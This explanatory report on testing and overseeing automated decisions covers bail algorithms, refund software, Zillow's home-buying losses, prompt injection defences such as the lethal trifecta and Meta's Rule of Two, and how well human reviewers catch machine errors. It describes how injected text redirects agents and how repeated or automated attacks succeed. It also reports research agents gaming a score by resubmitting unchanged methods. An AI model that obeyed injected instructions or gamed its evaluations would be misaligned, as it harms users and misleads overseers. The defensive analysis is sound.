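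A court can't release dangerous defendants at random to see what happens, so Angelova and colleagues compared stricter and more lenient judges in their bail study. Another method, used in an experiment described below, is to randomise the advice judges receive rather than their decisions.

### Early measures that drift

An organisation that cannot wait for the real result usually judges decisions by a proxy, something it can see sooner. The five-year lender might count borrowers who miss a payment in the first six months. Early missed payments often predict default, so the proxy works well at first.

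Problems start when the lender uses the proxy to choose software or reward staff. Loans with a low introductory rate will seem excellent, because hardly anyone misses a payment until the rate rises in the second year and defaults begin. The six-month figure improves even as the lending gets worse, and the lender may not find out for years.

Each time a group of loans reaches the end of its term, the lender should compare the loans' six-month figures with their final results. It should also keep at least one measure that nobody uses to tune the software or set bonuses. If the six-month figures improve and this measure does not, the figures have probably stopped tracking the goal.

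### Silent running

An organisation can collect much of the evidence it needs before it hands over any decisions. The cheapest method is to run the software silently. It records its decision on every case, while people continue to decide as before without seeing its answers.

Staff must not see the software's answers during the trial, because otherwise it measures how well they work with the software's advice. If each claim is either valid or not, only the claims on which the staff and the software disagree need checking to compare their error rates, since on the rest they are both right or both wrong. If they agree on 940 of 1,000 claims, a senior colleague can settle the other 60 without knowing which answer came from whom. Suppose the software was right about 35 and the staff about 25. That suggests the software makes ten fewer errors per 1,000 claims, but chance alone would produce a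 split at least this uneven about one time in four, so the shop should continue the trial.

Silent running also exposes common faults, such as missing data or a date in the wrong format, without risk to customers. It doesn't solve the problem of selective labels, because an applicant the officer refused has no result even if the software would have approved them. It also can't show how shoppers would respond to a price that the software proposed but the manager never charged.

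### A randomised holdout

A randomised holdout fills some of these gaps. The organisation lets the software decide most cases but sends a random share to people, whose results serve as a comparison. It can also begin by letting the software decide a small random share, and increase that share as the evidence comes in.

The comparison matters because error rates can rise for reasons unrelated to the software. If the refund software's error rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent in December, the update may be at fault, or Christmas claims may be harder. If the staff's error rate on their random share of claims has doubled too, harder claims are probably the cause.

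Comparisons over time are much less reliable. Many US courts use a formula called the Public Safety Assessment to estimate a defendant's risk before trial, and studies of what happened after courts adopted it have conflicting results. According to a review in the supplement to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, failures to appear in court fell from 30 to 24 percent in one study but rose over the longer term in another. Courts often adopted the formula along with other reforms, so its own effect is hard to isolate.

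A holdout needs many cases because the organisation has to estimate two error rates instead of comparing one with a known figure. Telling a 2 percent error rate from a 4 percent one as reliably as in the refund example takes about 1,000 cases in each of two equal groups. A business that makes 50 decisions a day needs about 40 days to collect them, and one that makes 5,000 a day needs less than half a day.

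If the software is better, customers whose cases go to staff get worse decisions. But giving staff a share of the cases keeps them in practice and gives the organisation fresh examples of human decisions. The cases must be chosen at random, because the comparison between staff and software is invalid if staff can pick the interesting ones.

### Scoring the person, the machine and both

An organisation that has to leave the final decision to a person can still learn how well the machine would have done alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compare decisions made by a person alone, by a person with the machine's advice, and by the machine alone.

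The researchers used the method in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a promise to return to court or to demand a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment produces a recommendation from nine facts about the person's age and criminal history. The researchers computed it for every case but showed it to the judge only in randomly selected cases.

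The design gets around selective labels with a simple piece of arithmetic. Take two invented groups of 1,000 defendants each:

| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with it |
|---|---|---|
| Released without a deposit | 700 | 680 |
| Released, then got into trouble | 140 | 130 |
| Released and caused no trouble | 560 | 550 |

Nobody knows how many of the remaining defendants would have behaved well without a deposit. But because defendants were assigned to the two groups at random, the number who would have done so should be about the same in both. The judge with the recommendation released ten fewer of them, and so must have demanded a deposit from ten more. That judge also released ten fewer defendants who got into trouble. The recommendation prevented ten mistaken releases and caused ten unnecessary deposits, so accuracy did not change.

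The real results, from about 1,900 cases, were similar. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30 percent of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 25 percent when the judge had. The overall error rate did not measurably change.

The method gives a range instead of a single figure for the machine alone, because the judge required a deposit from some defendants whom the machine would have released. The range was still narrow enough to be useful. The formula alone was significantly less accurate than the judge at predicting failures to appear and new violent crime, mainly because it would have required deposits from too many people who would have behaved well. A language model alone also did worse than the judge. Today's models may do better, and researchers could check this with the same data, since the method can assess any rule based on the recorded facts.

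This seems to conflict with the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which the algorithm beat 90 percent of the judges. But the two studies covered different places and algorithms, and asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so the algorithm was not penalized if it was too strict. Ben-Michael and colleagues scored the algorithm's actual recommendations. A formula can rank defendants well and still set the cutoff in the wrong place, and changing the cutoff is much easier than building a better formula.

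The method requires that defendants do not know whether the judge saw the recommendation, because knowing could directly affect their behaviour. It works for any yes-or-no decision where the organisation can randomly show or withhold the machine's advice, including many in medicine and lending. But it doesn't shorten the wait for results, so a lender with five-year loans would still need five years for a full answer.

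### Research with and without a score

In AI research, the same generation of models does very well at work with fast, clear feedback and poorly at work without it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes to flatter them. Each kind already had public tests that produce a score. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score, while reading what the other agents had tried.

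The agents reduced all ten problems. Experienced safety researchers had contributed ideas for seven of them, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues say the comparison was uneven. The 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but they couldn't see its score and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts per problem, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero while leaving the model's general abilities intact. The researchers might have corrected this if they had seen the results. The experiment therefore shows the value of quick feedback at least as clearly as the agents'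 skill.

It also shows how carefully an organisation must protect a score that software is trying to raise. Agents working towards a single test found methods that did not work in other situations, so the experimenters scored them on three to five tests at once and kept another hidden. The best methods also worked on the hidden test. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating. Most of the 39 resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

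Chen and colleagues expect slower progress where feedback is slower. An agent that gets one result a week can't try 150 methods in two days. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them.

Decisions about which research to do can't be scored quickly. A proposal may take months to carry out, and people may still disagree afterwards about whether it was worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tested whether models agree with experienced safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Most models did no better than chance.

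People also found this hard, and before any discussion the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues reached 77 percent by letting pairs of researchers discuss their disagreements, then keeping only judgements where a researcher was strongly confident and the gap in quality was large. The 77 percent figure therefore describes only the clearest cases. It also measures agreement rather than success, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded. Kahneman and Klein would warn that researchers who feel confident and agree with one another may still be wrong.

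The models had at least one correctable fault. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs. On pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 percent accuracy.

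Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

Two other tests from autumn 2026 support the same conclusion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI research proposals with published human papers. In blind ratings, experts placed the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on chance of success. In *rTaste* (2026), agents read new papers and suggested small, cheap follow-up experiments. About three in five of the larger models' suggestions met the study's standard, but the models were worse at judging their own suggestions.

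A research group could therefore let agents search for methods wherever it has good tests, and keep people involved in choosing the problems and the tests. It shouldn't assume that people are reliable at this, since they have little feedback either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where work is hard to check, research by AI agents could contain serious errors that neither the agents nor the people supervising them notice. The researchers would then believe they had made a system safe when they had not, and might stop working on the problem.

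## Inputs from people who gain by fooling the decider

An organisation that measures its software's error rate on past cases assumes that future cases will be similar. This is reasonable for software that orders yoghurt for a shop, because shoppers don't try to make its forecasts wrong. But a customer can gain $60 by falsely claiming that a vase is broken, so dishonest customers look for the kinds of claim that refund software handles worst.

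Suppose the software gets 40 of 1,000 claims wrong, and it always pays one kind of claim, which accounts for ten of the 1,000. If dishonest customers find this out and send another 100 false claims of that kind, the software will make 140 errors in 1,100 claims. Its error rate will rise from 4 to about 13 percent without any change to the software. A silent trial would not have revealed this problem to the shop, because customers have no reason to fool software that isn't deciding anything yet.

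The shop can roughly gauge its exposure to deception by listing who supplies each input and what they would gain from an error. A customer can't easily alter a courier's delivery record, but the photograph and description of the damage come from the customer, who wants the money.

### Applicants who change what the software measures

Machine-learning researchers call one version of this problem strategic classification. They treat it as a game in which the organisation chooses a rule, and applicants who know or can guess the rule then decide whether to change their answers.

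Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of at least 600. Applicants can raise their score for $10 a point without becoming more likely to repay, and a loan is worth slightly more than $200 to them. Everyone who scores between 580 and 599 will pay to reach 600, and the lender will approve people it meant to refuse.

A lender that expects this can raise the cut-off to 620. Only applicants with a true score of at least 600 will then find it worth reaching, so the lender approves the people it wanted to approve. But good borrowers with scores from 600 to 619 have to spend up to $200 each on raising their scores, and the lender refuses any who don't know how. If dishonest applicants can raise their scores more cheaply than honest ones, no cut-off separates the two groups.

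Some borrowers raise their credit scores by becoming safer borrowers, for example by paying off a credit card. A lender should therefore prefer inputs that applicants can improve only by becoming a better risk. It should also get those inputs from someone with no interest in the decision. For example, it can ask the bank, rather than the applicant, for an account balance.

A model trained on past cases can't by itself identify which inputs applicants can now easily fake. It gives weight to whatever used to predict repayment, such as a well-written application, even though many applicants can now produce one with ChatGPT. Removing such an input may make the model score worse on old data but judge new applicants better.

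### Sellers who know more than the model

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes directly from owners in 2018. It based its offers on software estimates of what each home would sell for. In November 2021 the company announced that it would stop. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter, and it planned to cut about 25% of its staff.

Homeowners often know things that no database contains, such as a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour. This leads to adverse selection, in which the people who accept an offer are mostly those who were offered too much.

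Suppose a company offers to buy 100 homes. Half are worth $20,000 more than the offer and half are worth $20,000 less, so the offers are right on average. If 20 percent of owners in the first group and 80 percent in the second accept, the company buys 10 homes for too little and 40 for too much. It overpays by an average of $12,000 a home, although a test on all 100 would find no bias. Cutting every offer by $12,000 would not fully solve the problem, because more owners in the first group would then refuse.

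The share of Zillow's loss that came from adverse selection is disputed. Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. Price growth slowed in the second half of 2021, which reduced the value of Zillow's homes regardless of what the sellers had known. According to press reports, Zillow had also made higher offers in a push to buy more homes. Opendoor, a rival that bought from similar owners, stayed in the business, which suggests that well-informed sellers were not the whole problem.

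These explanations overlap, though. If software overestimates prices in one city and underestimates them in another, the errors cancel out on average, but more owners will accept offers in the first city. Zillow bought nearly 10,000 homes in the quarter of the write-down, more than twice as many as in the quarter before. The increase is consistent with offers having become too generous, but Zillow was also trying to grow.

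A company could separate the two causes by following the homes whose owners refused its offer. Many of those owners later sell to someone else at a price the company can look up. If these homes also sell for much less than the forecast, the forecast was wrong for the whole market. If they sell for more, relative to the forecast, than the homes the company bought, the owners who accepted probably knew of problems the forecast missed. An inspector can find some of these problems before a purchase, such as a damp cellar, but can miss others, such as a difficult neighbour who is out that day.

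### Text that gives instructions to the machine

Borrowers and home sellers can mislead software about facts, but someone who writes to an AI agent can also try to change what the agent does. Prompt injection is text, placed in something an agent reads, that the agent treats as an instruction. Willison, the developer who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that a language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as a single sequence of text, so it has no reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow.

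The risk grows as agents handle more outside material. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public competition to find such weaknesses in agents that process emails, documents and code. The research team includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes. Gray Swan, the security company that employs the lead researchers, now uses attacks from its competitions as standard tests.

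Resistance to these attacks has improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the share of attacks in third-party material that the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so about one-eighteenth as many got through. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, from the same family, resisted 97.13 percent, which means it would let through almost 14 times as many attacks as Astra.

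Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Safeguards around a model also matter. In Anthropic's figures for agents that use a web browser, reported by VentureBeat, 5.9 percent of attacks succeeded against even the most resistant model listed without safeguards. With safeguards, 0.5 percent succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8.

Auto mode is an automated check that reviews each action a coding agent is about to take and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on.

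| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks, per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacks, per attempt | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with safeguards | Anthropic's browser tests | 0.5% |
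| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with auto mode | Trajectory Labs' attacks, per attempt | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's equivalent check | Trajectory Labs' attacks, per attempt | 5.83% |

Only rows from the same test can be compared. Even if all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 0.4 percent. But the ten repeats of each scenario have a lot in common, so the evidence is closer to 72 trials, which can't rule out a rate of 4 percent on new kinds of scenario. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison writes that he would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem but wants more independent confirmation.

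A newer model can also be worse at resisting attacks. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's own test of known attacks, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. An organisation therefore needs to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model behind an agent.

### Trying again

An attacker needs only one success and can often keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be 2 percent after 10 attempts, 19 percent after 100 and 88 percent after 1,000.

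Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests, attackers facing no safeguards had a 17.8 percent chance of succeeding on the first attempt and a 78.6 percent chance of succeeding by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the chance would have reached 78.6 percent after about eight. Some tasks were probably easy to subvert while others resisted nearly every attempt. With safeguards, the chance of success by the 200th attempt was still 57.1 percent, so a defence that stops most single attempts may do much less against a patient attacker.

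People can keep testing a fixed automated rule until they find an input that fools it. The rule gives the same answer to the same input at any hour, and it doesn't detect repeated attempts unless its designers make it keep track of who is asking. A weakness found in one shop's software also works in every other shop that uses it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a competition in November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get AI models to misbehave. That is more than 1,200 attempts each, far more than a refund clerk would tolerate. Only 2.8 percent of the attempts worked, but about a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. The competition covered many kinds of misbehaviour, not only prompt injection.

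Attackers can automate their work too. OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red to search for successful attacks and tested it on scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of them, compared with 13 percent for human testers. OpenAI uses it to train newer models to resist such attacks, which helps explain their better scores, but other people could build similar tools.

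Limiting the number of attempts is a simple defence. After two refusals, a shop can stop processing a customer's claims automatically and pass the next one to staff, who can see the earlier claims. It can also avoid revealing exactly which detail caused a refusal, though a lender may be legally required to explain its decisions.

### People are deceived too

Giving the decision to a person slows an attacker down but does not stop the deception. In 2024 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints of business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. Reported losses were about $2.8 billion. Early that year, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with impostors who appeared to be senior colleagues.

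These figures show that people often fall for such fraud, but nobody counts the fraudulent requests that staff ignore, so the share of attempts that succeed is unknown. The figures therefore can't show whether a person or an AI agent is easier to fool.

People and software tend to miss different things. A clerk may notice that a message is more polite than the finance director's usual writing, while software can compare an account number with those on every invoice the supplier has sent. But a clerk who only rereads a forged invoice that the software has accepted adds little, just as a doctor adds little to an AI system when both rely on the same scan.

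### Never all three at once

No filter catches every injection, so in June 2025 Willison proposed limiting what a successful one could do. He argued that an agent becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta and advises people to avoid it. Companies sell filters that they claim catch 95 percent of attacks, but Willison considers that a failing grade in security because attackers will look for the other 5 percent.

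Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

A person must approve the actions of an agent that needs all three, unless the developer has another reliable way to validate them. Willison (2025) notes in *New prompt injection papers* that the rule drew on both the lethal trifecta and a similar rule from Google's Chrome team.

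Meta's main example is an assistant that reads and answers a user's email. There are three ways to make it comply:

| Property to remove | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Process email only from trusted senders, such as close friends |
| Private data | Work in a test environment without the user's real inbox |
| Acting externally | Send email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |

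Our refund shop would have the same problem with an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their past orders and issues refunds. It could divide the work between two agents. The first reads the message and fills in a form with the order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. The second never sees the message and decides from the form and the shop's own records. This follows a design principle, which Willison quotes from an earlier paper, that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. A customer can no longer give instructions to the agent that pays. They can still lie about the vase, but the shop already knows how to limit false claims.

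The rule depends on classifying systems correctly. A developer might conclude that an agent has only two of the properties if it reads messages from strangers and places orders, although it has no private data. But the ordering system is itself sensitive, so the agent has all three. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's ordinary mistakes, or false statements that an injection puts into its answers.

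OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which Willison welcomed in June 2026, applies the same idea by restricting the network requests through which ChatGPT could send data to an attacker. It uses fixed rules instead of an AI system that could be fooled. Injected text can still distort an answer, and OpenAI's head of security says the mode is not for everyone because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

Agents have become more resistant to attacks since 2025, which weakens the case for the rule where little is at stake. But an agent that lets through 0.21 percent of attacks would still obey about 21 of every 10,000 malicious messages. That may be tolerable if the worst result is a silly reply, but not if each of those messages could empty a company's account.

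### Approval and its alternatives

Asking a person to approve an agent's actions works only if the person pays attention. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 97 percent of permission requests. To see what users might be missing, the company had a research vendor replace one request with a clearly dangerous command for each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused it in 13.6 percent of cases, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

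Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval but points out that it still misses 11 percent. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

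The same users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, so people seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Approval is therefore more useful for a few consequential actions than for every small step. OpenAI tested a policy that tells an agent when to stop and ask its user, for example before a purchase. In deliberately difficult simulated office work, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8 to 4.3 percent with the more careful GPT-6 Astra.

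Confirming a request through a second channel takes much less judgement than recognising a forgery. If an email asks a company to pay a supplier into a new account, an employee calls the supplier on the number already in the company's records. This works even if the email is convincing, because the fraudster did not supply the number. Software can do the same by sending a message to the contact address on file. A call to the senior colleagues' usual numbers would probably have exposed the fraud at Arup.

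Suppose that one in 1,000 requests to change a supplier's bank details is false and would cost $20,000. If a call costs $10 and catches 90 percent of the false requests, it prevents an average loss of $18 per request. Calling before every payment to an established account would cost far more and catch little fraud. The payment system should refuse to use new details until someone has recorded the call, because fraudsters often press staff to hurry.

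Caps on amounts limit losses from deception as well as from ordinary errors. Willison recommends strict spending limits on any account whose passwords a coding agent can see. But fraudsters who know that a shop automatically pays refunds up to $100 will claim $99, so the shop also needs a limit on each customer's total refunds over several months.

Random audits can discourage false claims before anyone makes them. Let g be what a customer gains from a false claim, F what they lose if the shop catches them, and a the share of claims that the shop audits. If an audit always exposes a false claim, cheating doesn't pay when:

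a > g / (g + F)

Suppose a shop closes the accounts of people it catches making false claims for a $60 refund. If an account is worth $540 to its owner, auditing just over 10 percent of claims is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. At $5 an audit, this costs about 50 cents per claim, against $5 for checking them all. If the shop only refuses the claim, a cheater loses nothing by being caught, so the shop would have to audit every claim to remove the incentive.

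The shop has to audit claims at random, because customers could learn to avoid a fixed rule such as auditing everything above $80. The audits also show how many false claims the software is paying, which the shop's ordinary records cannot. But audits deter only people with something to lose. Someone who opened an account that morning to send a false claim doesn't care whether the shop closes it, so for new accounts the shop should rely on low limits and confirmation through a second channel.

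## Whether human review works in practice

An organisation may have good reason to give a decision to a person, because the person has information the model lacks or because an error would be too serious to risk without a second look. But a reviewer who is rushed or out of practice may catch few of the software's mistakes.

### Enough people and enough time

Suppose software settles 2,000 insurance claims a day and a person has to review each one. At 3 minutes a claim, that takes 100 hours a day. A reviewer who works eight hours spends perhaps six of them on claims and the rest on breaks, meetings and phone calls, so the insurer needs 17 reviewers at work every day. At $30 an hour, they cost $4,080 a day, or about $2 a claim.

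Seventeen reviewers can handle 2,040 claims a day, only 40 more than arrive on a normal day. If 2,600 claims arrive after a storm, 560 are left over, and the reviewers need 14 working days to clear them. With twenty reviewers, the backlog would be gone the next day. A short-staffed team will probably just review claims faster, and the insurer's records will still show that a person reviewed every claim.

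| Claims reviewed per day | Minutes per claim | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 | 17 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 6 |
| 200 | 10 | 6 |
| 200 | 3 | 2 |

Six reviewers can give every claim a minute or give one claim in ten a thorough review. Organisations often choose the first without noticing, because they set the number of staff before working out how long a review takes. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, raised a similar problem when he spoke to the Financial Times about Google's automatic spam protection for Gmail. He said that the people overseeing such systems have tight schedules and many cases, and may also not be good at judging which accounts to ban, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

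### When the person cannot act in time

Some decisions must be made within seconds, so hiring more people doesn't help. A fighter pilot, for example, may faint in a sharp turn, or may be too disoriented or fixed on a target to notice the ground approaching. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

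Older ground-collision systems sounded a warning, which is useless to an unconscious pilot. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* argues that large reductions in accidents require a system that takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot. Auto GCAS, the system the US Air Force adopted, keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up now and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When waiting any longer would make a crash unavoidable, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs.

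Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a dive. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, knew that the student had less than four seconds to live. The student's F-16 automatically rolled upright, climbed and levelled off.

*Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions. Both organisations helped develop the system, which may bias their figures, but it acts so late that few of the 13 pilots could have saved themselves.

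The decision to pull an aircraft up before it hits the ground is a good one to automate for three reasons. The system only has to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground, which is easy to do from physics. A mistaken recovery usually causes only a few seconds of unwanted climbing. The pilot flies the aircraft the rest of the time and, according to Defence Blog, can override the system. This arrangement follows the 1951 advice that machines should monitor people.

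In many partly automated cars, the software drives until it meets something it can't handle, then asks the driver to take over. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* cites a review by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took about three seconds on average to respond to such requests. A car on a motorway travels about 90 metres in that time. So the driver has to deal with the hardest part of the journey with little time to prepare. An insurer makes the same mistake if its software holds a difficult claim for a month and passes it to staff an hour before the legal deadline.

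### Errors that reviewers hardly ever see

Suppose the insurer does have enough staff. A reviewer who spends 3 minutes on each claim checks 120 a day. If the software gets 1 percent of them wrong, the reviewer sees about one error a day. If a better version gets 0.1 percent wrong, the reviewer sees one error about every eight working days and learns from the other 959 or so claims to expect none.

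People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers searched for a tool in cluttered pictures, rather like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did, largely because they gave up searching sooner.

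Tiredness also makes human review less reliable. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, describes several studies in which people could not monitor a system attentively for hours. It also notes that operators tend to trust systems too much when they fail only once in 10 million hours of use.

Some of this inattention is reasonable from the reviewer's point of view. After 5,000 correct decisions, checking the next one carefully is very unlikely to change anything, and the reviewer still has 40 claims to finish before going home. If one missed error would cost the insurer $1 million, the insurer may still want every claim checked carefully, but telling reviewers to concentrate won't help much.

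### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence. It produces two kinds of error. People fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or they act on a wrong instruction even though other information in front of them contradicts it.

In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had only the instruments, which were always accurate, and others also had a computer aid that usually warned them of problems. When the aid missed a problem, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid told students to do something that the instruments showed to be wrong, they did it about 65 percent of the time. An aid that is usually right can therefore make people worse at handling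 the cases where it fails, which are the ones an organisation wants a person to catch.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automation bias in 2010. They concluded that experts are as prone to it as beginners, that training and instructions do not prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. They attributed it mainly to people with several tasks shifting their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. The problem is therefore worst for busy people, who are also the most likely to have an automated aid.

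Most of that research dealt with alarms and simple recommendations. A language model also gives fluent reasons for its answer, and can do so even when the answer is wrong. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included checking its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent, and the others scored 84.9 percent. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three cases by an average of about 23 points.

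People can also make the opposite mistake and give the machine too little weight, as they did in the fact-checking and radiology experiments. The fact-checkers had to give their own opinion on every statement, and their usual mistake was holding on to it too firmly, although they also worked less when the machine seemed certain. A reviewer who only has to accept or reject the machine's answer may never form an opinion of their own. The radiologists who followed an AI system for two years also came to reject far fewer of its warnings. Overall, people seem to disagree with machines often enough, but in the wrong cases.

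Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that many organisations automate decisions without meaning to. They buy a tool to support their staff, but the tool does the analysis and proposes the answer, so the staff end up supervising it.

### Approval by habit

Coding agents, which write and run software for their users, provide the best recent data on how people review a machine's actions, because the companies that make them can count how often users approve those actions. Users of Anthropic's agent approve nearly all of its permission requests. A careful reviewer would do the same if nearly all the requests were safe, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Stronger evidence of carelessness is that paid testers refused few planted dangerous commands.

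People also turn off approval requests when they can. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of the agent's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules would allow almost any command. About 62 percent of users had at least once turned off the checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A company that requires approval of every step may have much less review than it thinks.

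Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. When users approved each action themselves, 6.3 percent of these sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. When an automated check replaced the user's approval, 2.4 percent did. This comparison is much weaker than the one with planted commands, because users chose which mode to work in and a model graded the harm. Anthropic was also about to make the automated check its default.

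In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let an AI agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent (a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user). Anthropic thinks users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

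This is the most favorable reading of the data, though it may well be right. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers the same figures under a headline saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Experienced users still let about 91 percent of turns run without interruption. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction no matter how well people supervise them. Only some of the interruptions caught a mistake. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

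People also supervised complex tasks less than simple ones. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. These figures probably overstate human involvement, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The agent made up some of the difference by asking questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

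Watching and interrupting suits software development, where the user can run the program, see that it fails and go back to an earlier version. It does not suit actions that finish before anyone can react, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions were irreversible, so requiring approval only for those would eliminate nearly all approval requests.

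### Skills that fade

Reviewers rely on knowing how to do a task to judge a machine's work on it, and they may lose that knowledge if the machine does all of the work. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* warns that when a system returns control to people, their skills may have weakened and they may no longer know what the system was handling.

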